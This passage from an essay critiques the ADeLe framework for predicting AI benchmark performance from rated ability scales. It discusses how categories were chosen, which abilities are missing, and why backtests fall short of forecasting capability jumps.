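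*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives a similar example, a question that asks for the distance between two villages and supplies documents from which a careful reader could calculate it. The question seems to demand attention and geometry, but a model that already knows the distance needs neither. Litt's lost bet on mathematics involved a similar mistake.

The ADeLe Team argues in a 2026 blog post that researchers cannot reliably identify abilities from models' scores alone, without using human categories. Statistical methods rely on differences between models, so they cannot detect an ability that nearly every model has or nearly every model lacks. Studies using these methods have found one, two or three underlying abilities, depending on the models and tests they included. The argument is a strong one for anyone interested in jumps, because an ability that all current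 models lack could be the one that matters next.

Zhou and colleagues defend their own choice of categories less convincingly, saying the initial list is "not that relevant" as long as researchers use real results to find which abilities matter for a given model. But they also tested Bloom's taxonomy of educational goals and a list of common chatbot uses, and both scored only 0.66 on familiar tasks, compared with 0.84 for their own list, so the choice can matter. Selecting abilities by results also brings back hindsight. Logical reasoning was the second most informative number for the Llama models and the fifth for OpenAI's, but it was not in the top ten for DeepSeek's. A forecaster who had learned from one family which abilities to watch could have watched the wrong ones in another.

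An ability may also be missing from the list. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their scales do not properly cover navigation and leave out images and robotics. The questions also involve little of the interaction with an environment that AI agents need. In the hacking tests of late 2026, the decisive ability was probably original security research, for which the list has no scale. Some of it might count as critical thinking or abstraction, but designing an experiment on a live network and reacting to the result is quite unlike answering a written question.

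The researchers reply that others can add scales and harder questions without making the old results useless, since each model's scores do not depend on other models. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has reused the rubrics to study models' propensities, meaning how they tend to behave. This reuse supports the claim that the framework can grow. But people can add an ability only after they think of it, and the method cannot show that a future task will need an ability not on the list.

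### The four questions

The abilities had names before the predictor saw a question's result, and most of the cognitive ones date from 2019. Testers could measure them in existing models, including some that did badly at almost everything. The measurements are weakest at the top of the scales, where a forecaster in 2026 most needs them.

The method that performed best learns a new combination rule from each model's answers, so its rule was not fixed in advance. The formula that needs no training comes closer to a fixed rule, but its best version reached an AUROC of only 0.76. Zhou and colleagues identified that version by comparing several on the same results.

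The predictions could have failed, and they were noticeably less accurate on new benchmarks. But they are backtests, because the models had already answered the hidden questions, and they concern single questions rather than capability jumps. A stricter test would be to publish expected ability scores for the next generation of models and ratings of a benchmark on which current models score near zero, then wait for the results.
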